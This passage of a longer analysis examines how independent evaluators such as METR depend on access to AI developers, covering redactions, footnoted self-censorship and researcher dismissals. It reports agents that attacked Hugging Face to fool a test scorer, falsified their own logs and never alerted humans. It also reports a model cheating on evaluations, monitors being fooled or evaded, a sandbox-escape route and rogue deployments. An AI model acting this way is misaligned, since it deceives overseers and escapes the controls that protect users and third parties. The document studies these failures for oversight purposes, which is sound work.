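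Anthropic redacted nothing and did not use its veto, even though METR publicly rejected the company's main argument. This is better evidence of tolerance for criticism than the OpenAI cases. But METR agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. No published review in this series shows how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

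In May 2026 METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. METR first negotiated agreements with the four companies. According to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), the assessments involved technical access to each company's models and a review of non-public information about capabilities, alignment and control measures.

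METR then tested the most capable internal models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). It also studied how the companies used agents internally, incidents the companies had privately reported to it, and the systems that monitored for misbehaviour. In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

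METR first prepared a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the joint report before METR published it, according to METR's posts about the project, which Backlist collects in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The private reports gave each company a fuller account than the public received, and they allowed METR to raise a criticism with a company even if the supporting evidence could not be published.

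METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, so the companies could largely keep their own confidential evidence out of the public report. The option to withdraw silently is nearly the strongest of the five powers, because readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report.

The approval step did not cover evidence that was already public, and METR drew its own conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

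The joint format probably made these statements easier to publish. METR's summary states the main conclusions for the companies as a group, so no single company had to bear all the embarrassment. Grouping the companies also makes the statements less useful to an outsider who wants to know which one has the weakest safeguards.

### When a trade secret is also the evidence

Evaluators have good reasons to let developers review drafts. Companies would share less if an evaluator could publish whatever it learned. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for companies to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. Some details could also help attackers, or a misaligned model that read the report.

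Developers also catch errors and supply missing facts. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR withdrew or downgraded several objections after Anthropic answered questions, and marked them as "resolved by private correspondence". The information did not always favour Anthropic, which disclosed flaws in one of its experiments. Those flaws had probably made the model look better at covert sabotage than it was, and the disclosure left METR slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors too.

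The same facts can be commercially valuable but also essential to judging risk. Someone assessing whether a company might lose control of its models needs to know how much computation went into a model, which training methods worked and how much faster research has become, all of which a competitor also wants to know.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the pace of research at the company, published on 5 November 2026. After about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the speedup. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the redactions had limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating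 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. Readers know that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing, but they cannot examine the reasons.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

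The argument against giving competitors a roadmap is reasonable, because a safety report that showed every competitor how to accelerate would defeat its own purpose. But the same argument could justify cutting almost any evidence that explains why a company is moving quickly, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides how far to apply it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider cannot tell which cuts protect the public and which protect only the company's lead.

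### What a redaction statement assures

In a redaction statement, the evaluator tells readers what the developer was allowed to change and whether it did. METR's notes on independence are early examples. The statement in the November 2026 report goes further, according to a German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and in return METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

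METR used that right when it wrote that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

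Redaction statements differ in how much they give a reader:

| What the evaluator states | What the reader learns | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had a right to review the draft | An interested party read the text first | Whether the review changed anything |
| The developer removed material at marked places | Where the evidence is incomplete | What the passages contained |
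| The removals did not affect the conclusions | The evaluator stands by its verdict | Whether another expert would agree |
| The conclusions depend on removed material | The visible evidence cannot carry the verdict alone | Whether the hidden evidence can |

These statements cover only changes to a draft that the developer has seen. An evaluator that left out a finding because it expected an objection could still truthfully report that the developer had changed nothing. Readers also get no redaction statement for a report that is never published. In the example of the ten reports, all eight published ones could include a true statement that their conclusions were unaltered.

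The evaluator also decides whether a removal was important, and access dependence can affect this decision. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted text could check that judgement. METR did this for Anthropic's own risk reports, but METR's reviews do not mention anyone who did the same for METR.

An evaluator's statement about its independence is worth more if the contract guarantees it, as the November 2026 terms with Anthropic did. METR's notes on its independence in evaluating the OpenAI models appeared in posts that needed OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI had to approve the warning as well as the findings.

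## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Their 91-page report, published on 26 August, is unusually useful for studying access dependence because METR dated the drafts, data requests and rounds of comments, and because the researchers admitted in a footnote that concern about relations with developers had affected their decisions.

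### The questions OpenAI allowed

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them in depth, and wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

A day later, METR and OpenAI reached a narrower agreement that allowed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark (the set of hacking tasks) contributed to their behaviour. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the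 agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

These choices affected the explanation that readers got. METR could report the benchmark creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. It could also report that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher noted that agents had learned in training to cooperate with each other in some cases, but METR could not pursue this. The report therefore explains the benchmark's role in the attack better than the role of OpenAI's training.

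OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated it and planned repairs.

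An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not test an explanation by running the model again under different conditions.

### How two days became six

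OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article syndicated in The Indian Express.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First visit. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. The full set of message-board entries arrived late on the last day. |
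| 1–2 August | METR submitted a report and said that it could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI commented, and METR sent a revised version. |
| 3 August | METR proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that the broader set would take substantial extra time. |
| 5–7 August | Second visit, with about 285 transcripts. METR's new report warned that they contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. |
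| 12–14 August | OpenAI returned comments and redactions, invited the researchers back and agreed to provide most of the data they now requested. |
| 15–16 August | Third visit. OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. |
| 19–24 August | METR submitted its expanded report. OpenAI returned comments and redactions on 20 August and final ones on 24 August. |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI published separate reports at the same time. |

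METR strengthened its case for more data by measuring how much was missing. Before submitting its report of 7 August, it randomly sampled 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. During the third visit, METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and believed it could attribute six more.

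The researchers learned only on their last visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the falsifications METR found were small tests. A report based on the first two visits alone would not have included this warning about its evidence.

Three people could not read all this material in six days. Semafor estimated that the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for this analysis, and OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. The credits let OpenAI decide how much analysis METR could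 do while it had access to the logs.

The AI analysis may have made the report milder. Wijk described it as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed the problem and warned that other summaries might also be too charitable, or might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Such errors do not come from a wish to please OpenAI, but more time with the logs would have let METR check more by hand.

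### What OpenAI changed in the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publicly describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The paraphrases preserve the general meaning but lose detail. In one, "[Excitement]" replaces whatever the agent wrote when a trick worked. Outsiders would need the original words to judge how an agent regarded its own conduct.

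OpenAI also removed some context about the main model's training and use, and part of a method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts. METR marked these cuts, so readers at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and METR responded with corrections and with edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". The published version does not mark these changes, so readers cannot tell which findings METR moved or which passages it reworded. Some of the changes probably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than METR did. But a change of emphasis can matter as much as a deletion, because far fewer people will read a finding on the fortieth page than on the first.

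OpenAI received six versions of METR's report between 1 and 21 August, and METR wrote that its investigation had partly informed OpenAI's own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI could therefore write its report knowing what METR was likely to publish, while METR had no chance to respond to OpenAI's.

### Footnote 5

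In its fifth footnote, attached to the sentence about edits to emphasis and tone, METR acknowledges that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and says it wants to reduce the disincentives for companies to share information about incidents voluntarily. The researchers write that they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope.

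The footnote is direct evidence that access dependence can influence a report. Brundage and colleagues argued from incentives that evaluators might feel such pressure. Here the evaluators wrote that they felt it and that it affected their decisions. They mention no threat from OpenAI. They describe both METR's own need for good relations and a public-spirited wish to keep developers inviting outsiders of any kind.

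METR doesn't identify the judgment calls in the footnote. It may have accepted a paraphrase when it could have argued for the exact words, which would usually make little difference to readers. It may also have moved a criticism of OpenAI further down or dropped a remark that the evidence supported. METR doesn't say whether the considerations made the report milder or harsher, though fear of deterring developers is much more likely to make it milder. The researchers may not know how large the effect was, since they cannot compare their report with one written without this concern.

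METR's assurance covers only the claims it made about the seven questions. It does not cover tone, emphasis, or claims that METR decided not to make. The footnote shows that METR had a motive to soften its reporting and that this motive affected some decisions, but it doesn't show that METR softened any particular finding. Trusting METR less than an evaluator that discloses nothing would be a mistake, because that evaluator may have made the same compromises.

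The report can be roughly compared with what its researchers said elsewhere. Within days, Cotra published her own account, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, in which she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The report's core takeaways include nothing comparable. This could reflect restraint, but Cotra was giving a personal judgement that her co-authors may not have shared, and none of the seven questions was about how close the agents had come to a takeover. Her post is also evidence against a strong chilling effect, since she published a much more alarming view under her own name despite OpenAI's terms and METR's need for access.

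### Objections to the scope and to the wording

Much of the criticism was about what METR was allowed to examine. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

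Later information supports him. According to OpenAI's report, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, and Platformer found OpenAI's discussion of this minimal. In Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview after publication, Cotra said OpenAI's report seemed to show that later agents found the earlier messages and built on them. They apparently completed a project that METR had never seen succeed. The cut-off date therefore excluded the outcome of something METR had been studying.

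Forum commenters also objected to the small team, the list of permitted questions and the lack of access to the main model. One argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI would not let it examine how the agents' plans began. Withdrawal would have denied OpenAI credit for inviting an outside investigation but left the company's own report as the only detailed account from inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. METR's report included many such messages.

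Protecting trade secrets did not require this scope. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though companies in those industries also care about intellectual property. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the criticism by calling the collaboration an important precedent and promising to use its lessons to better support future investigations.

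The additional data METR obtained answers only some of these objections. The number of transcripts rose from about 80 to about 1,300, which gave METR much better evidence on the permitted questions, but the dates and the questions stayed the same. METR disclosed these limits, so they are not evidence that it understated its findings. They also do not show that it accepted the narrow terms out of fear. Its earlier proposal shows that it wanted a broader investigation, but outsiders do not know how hard it pressed OpenAI for one.

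Another forum commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could withhold free credits or future invitations if it disliked the findings. This objection does concern pressure to soften findings, and footnote 5 supports it. The severity of what METR published counts against it. The report describes agents that knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

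METR also corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said they did it to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR found that they could already generate the answers before the attack and were mainly looking for ways to disguise how they had obtained them. An evaluator determined to spare OpenAI embarrassment could have left the simpler, more comfortable explanation uncorrected.

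However, these severe findings mostly concern the agents, not the company. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and it conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini took both facts from OpenAI's report. METR's terms excluded the company's safeguards and response, where one would expect the most softening given Leicht's account of the market. The harshness of METR's report is therefore good evidence that it did not greatly soften its account of the agents, but weak evidence of how it would have written about failures by OpenAI's staff. The most plausible remaining concern is that METR made its wording and emphasis milder, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

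METR's relationship with OpenAI also went beyond this investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood took part in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, under terms that did not let them independently disclose redactions. In November OpenAI chose METR again, as one of the four assessors discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The August report evidently did not end METR's access. OpenAI may have been willing to tolerate criticism, or METR's careful drafting may have protected the relationship, and the new invitation is consistent with both.

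## Testimony and evidence of self-censorship

METR's footnote in the Hugging Face report is one evaluator's admission about one report. How often other evaluators hold back is harder to establish because self-censorship leaves no redacted passage for outsiders to find, so most of the evidence is testimony of varying quality. Someone who admits to holding back knows what happened. A named expert who describes other people's behaviour puts their own reputation at risk but may be guessing. An anonymous source may know more, but readers cannot judge the source's motives. An inference from incentives, such as Brundage and colleagues' argument, shows only that an evaluator would have a reason to hold back. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking evaluation staff whether they have held back.

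### What people in and around the field report

The first-hand admissions come almost entirely from METR. They include the footnote, METR's disclosure that its access gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with companies, and Barnes's remark that she did not want to penalise openness. Lawrence Chan's comment about staying on the companies' good side also draws on his time at METR, but he described a pressure and did not say he had changed a report. Other evaluators may feel as much pressure as METR but disclose less about it.

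Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later worked on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed him in the autumn of 2026. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already publicly promised them employee-like access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, and nobody had a good answer. This is a first-hand account of the auditors' weak position, from someone in dispute with the company. It doesn't show self-censorship, since the auditors he describes were asking for more.

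Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, gave the most direct of the named opinions. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, she said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that, without agreed standards, developers could gain leverage over what evaluators report by controlling the access they depend on. She was speaking about evaluators in general and identified no report that anyone had softened. Her use of "explicitly" suggests that some developers state the cost openly, but the article gives no example.

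The people NPR interviewed talked mostly about bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo said companies could almost dictate terms to evaluators, who had to decide how much their dignity would let them accept. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, called transparency "quite poor overall", and evaluators said there were no standards for what a report includes or leaves out. Stosz knows the contracts well, but he also represents organisations that want better ones. Weak bargaining power is a separate problem from softened reports, because an evaluator can accept poor terms and still write candidly about whatever the company lets it see.

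Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, so this part of the account no longer depends on unnamed sources. The account is evidence of what the companies wanted, but it does not show how evaluators responded.

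The most serious claim has the weakest sourcing. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wrote on an online forum that insiders had told him they would lose access to the models if they publicly said or did anything against AI companies. He did not say how many insiders had told him this, where they worked, or whether a developer had threatened them or they had assumed the risk. He also argues that the whole field of evaluation is harmful. One critic rejected his complaints about evaluators' friendships with company staff and thought the point about access was a much better criticism, but offered no evidence of his own.

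The claim that evaluators' staff feel unable to speak is too strong as a general rule. Apollo Research's Alex Meinke publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing the scope of an assessment while his team was working there, and Ajeya Cotra published her alarming account of the Hugging Face attack within days of METR's report. Some staff may still feel unable to speak, particularly those who are junior or work at small organisations.

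The same campaigner searched evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found two results at METR, one at Apollo Research and none at UK AISI. He took this as a sign that evaluators avoid the subject. Fear of losing access could explain the low counts, but an organisation that reports test results may have little reason to use the word, and some staff who worry about extinction may prefer to say so elsewhere.

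### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang, who had led a team at UK AISI, helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up.

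The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reconstructed the events from interviews with both sides. In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later joined the METR investigation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel and helped write a similar proposal in August. He says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. By his account, he shared it with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and he had removed company secrets.

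Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt about the Hugging Face logs through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. He says he also told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an internal leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned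 the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI linked their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both deny sharing confidential information. Korbak believes the company actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.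 Balesni believes it actually dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press (2026).

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received this access for recruiting and asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not act. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public still has no clear reason for her dismissal.

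OpenAI denies retaliating. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express, it said that a thorough investigation found the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation "uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company did not describe this further breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

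Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The leak gave it a reason to investigate that had nothing to do with METR's findings, and disappearing messages would look suspicious in any leak inquiry, even if, as Korbak says, they are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from its staff. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, collected earlier posts in which Balesni, while working at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Open dissent alone does not seem to have been enough for dismissal, because OpenAI dismissed far fewer people than the 394 employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed the petition for slower development.

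The three dismissed employees, however, were central to several efforts that constrained OpenAI, and they say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying so little, but its silence prevents anyone from testing its account. The known facts fit a real breach of policy, a pretext, or a minor breach that the company would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. They do not show that OpenAI punished an evaluator. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, according to the report on KJZZ. That could reflect caution about its access, but an outside organisation often has good reason to stay out of an employment dispute, especially one that involves its own confidential work.

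### When a developer's own staff stop talking

The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Other employees do not know what the further breach was. They know that two people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and that both say the company cited those contacts. Employees who cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are permitted have a reason to avoid all of them.

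Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has a grievance. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice or respect for the privacy of those involved.

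Evaluators depend on staff because they often don't know what to ask for. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator finds that a model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 100 test runs. Suppose an engineer knows that the model also did this once during ordinary work inside the company, and that the log is in a folder the evaluator doesn't know about. If she mentions it over lunch, the evaluator can request the log. If she is afraid to mention it, the evaluator truthfully reports that it found the behaviour only in tests.

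The loss is proportionally greatest for incidents that few people know about. Suppose ten employees know of an incident and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to the evaluator, independently of the others. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear halves each employee's chance of mentioning it, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 65%. If only two employees know, it falls from 36% to 19%. These figures are invented, and they probably understate the problem, because one frightening event can silence everyone at once.

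The evaluator is not censoring itself in these cases, because it never has the finding and its report matches the evidence it does have. Stronger publication rights or a redaction statement would not help, because the developer has removed nothing from the draft. Donors could make the evaluator less dependent on one company, but the engineer would be just as frightened. She needs protection for her own job and a clear rule about whom she may talk to. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess.

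OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 clarified some of the rules by restricting contact. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, the engineer in the example could not raise her concern quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps when the evaluator already knows whom to ask for.

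### Critical findings that evaluators did publish

Evaluators have also published findings that a developer would probably have preferred to keep quiet. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. R&D World reports that METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes raised it above 270 hours. Discarding those attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

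METR wrote that none of these figures was a robust measurement of what Sol, OpenAI's new model, could do, and that the model's cheating was the reason. It could instead have applied its usual rule, published 11.3 hours and mentioned the cheating further down. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff for this post, so people responsible for the company's reputation had a chance to object.

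Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observed that, alongside its criticism, METR spent a good part of its short summary on the reassuring point that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was in a test. Transformer suggested that this might complicate METR's reassurance. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may have stopped writing down that it recognises them. In the second case, its overt misbehaviour is a poorer guide to what monitors would miss. METR may have sincerely held the more reassuring view, so its emphasis does not prove that it softened anything.

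Sol's cheating was a fault in the model, but later findings also concerned the company's safeguards, which evaluators have more reason to criticize gently. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents could have used an exploit to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators said publicly that they had not verified the fixes. The published account was a broad summary of a 61-page internal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators left out their harshest findings.

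METR's president, Chris Painter, also submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and patterns of agent risk across the industry, according to METR (2026). METR could have declined to testify if it were determined to avoid offending developers.

If developers punished criticism by ending access, METR should have lost some by the end of 2026. Its list of publications and the companies' announcements show what happened instead:

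| METR's critical publication in 2026 | Access that followed |
|---|---|
| 8 May: rejects Anthropic's main argument that its model posed little risk from automated research | A test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, and employee-level access |
| 26 June: reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating prevented a robust measurement | Work inside OpenAI from July, on its monitoring system and on the Hugging Face attack |
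| 26 August: describes the conduct of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Selection in November as one of OpenAI's four assessors |
| 22 October: reports weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | The same November agreement, with a broader test of the monitors agreed in preliminary form |

The November agreement is especially informative because Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI signed even though METR had by then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected of leaking. But it offered METR a narrower assessment than METR had proposed, which could be a mild penalty, ordinary protection of trade secrets or a practical limit on a first attempt.

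Redwood Research was not among the four assessors, although one of its researchers had worked on each of the two OpenAI investigations. Nothing public shows that Redwood asked for a place or that OpenAI refused it one. METR's experience is also a poor guide to how developers treat smaller evaluators. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing one company's goodwill, and journalists would notice if a developer stopped working with it.

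### The missing case of retaliation

As of early December 2026, no public record appears to show a developer cutting off an evaluator because of a critical report. The nearest cases are Anthropic's revocation of OpenAI's access in 2025 and OpenAI's dismissal of some of its own researchers. OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic, however, and both companies denied that the revocation was connected with the tests. The forum claim about insiders describes a fear of losing access but gives no example of anyone who lost it.

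The simplest explanation is that developers do not retaliate. They may value the credibility a critical evaluator gives them, want the faults found, or fear the publicity that expelling a critic would bring. Their continued work with METR fits this explanation well.

If evaluators withhold the findings most likely to anger a developer, the developer never has to punish anyone, so successful deterrence would leave no record of retaliation. The published reports would be the ones evaluators judged safe, and the developer's calm response to them reveals little about how it would respond to the withheld findings. An evaluator that a developer did punish might also keep quiet, because other companies could deny it access if it complained.

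A small calculation shows how much the missing case is worth. Let r be the chance that a developer penalises an evaluator after a critical report, and d the chance that the public learns of the penalty and its cause. After n critical reports, the chance that no case has become public is:

(1 − r × d)ⁿ

Suppose r is 20%. If a developer expelled METR, outsiders would almost certainly find out, so d is close to 1. The chance of seeing no expulsion after the four publications in the table is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. It would be 100% if developers never retaliated, so the clean record is only about two and a half times as likely under that policy. A shorter testing window or a slower reply is much harder to recognise as a penalty. If d is 5% for such measures, the chance of a clean record is about 96%, so the lack of a known case is almost no evidence that developers don't use them.

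The calculation assumes that all critical reports are equally provocative. That would be false if evaluators were deterred from publishing the most provocative ones, because r could then be near zero for published reports and high for withheld ones. More reports like METR's would therefore add little evidence. A better test would be whether a developer invited back a small evaluator with few donors after it published a critical finding on a matter that cost the developer money or delayed a release.

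## Deeper access and tighter terms for embedded evaluators

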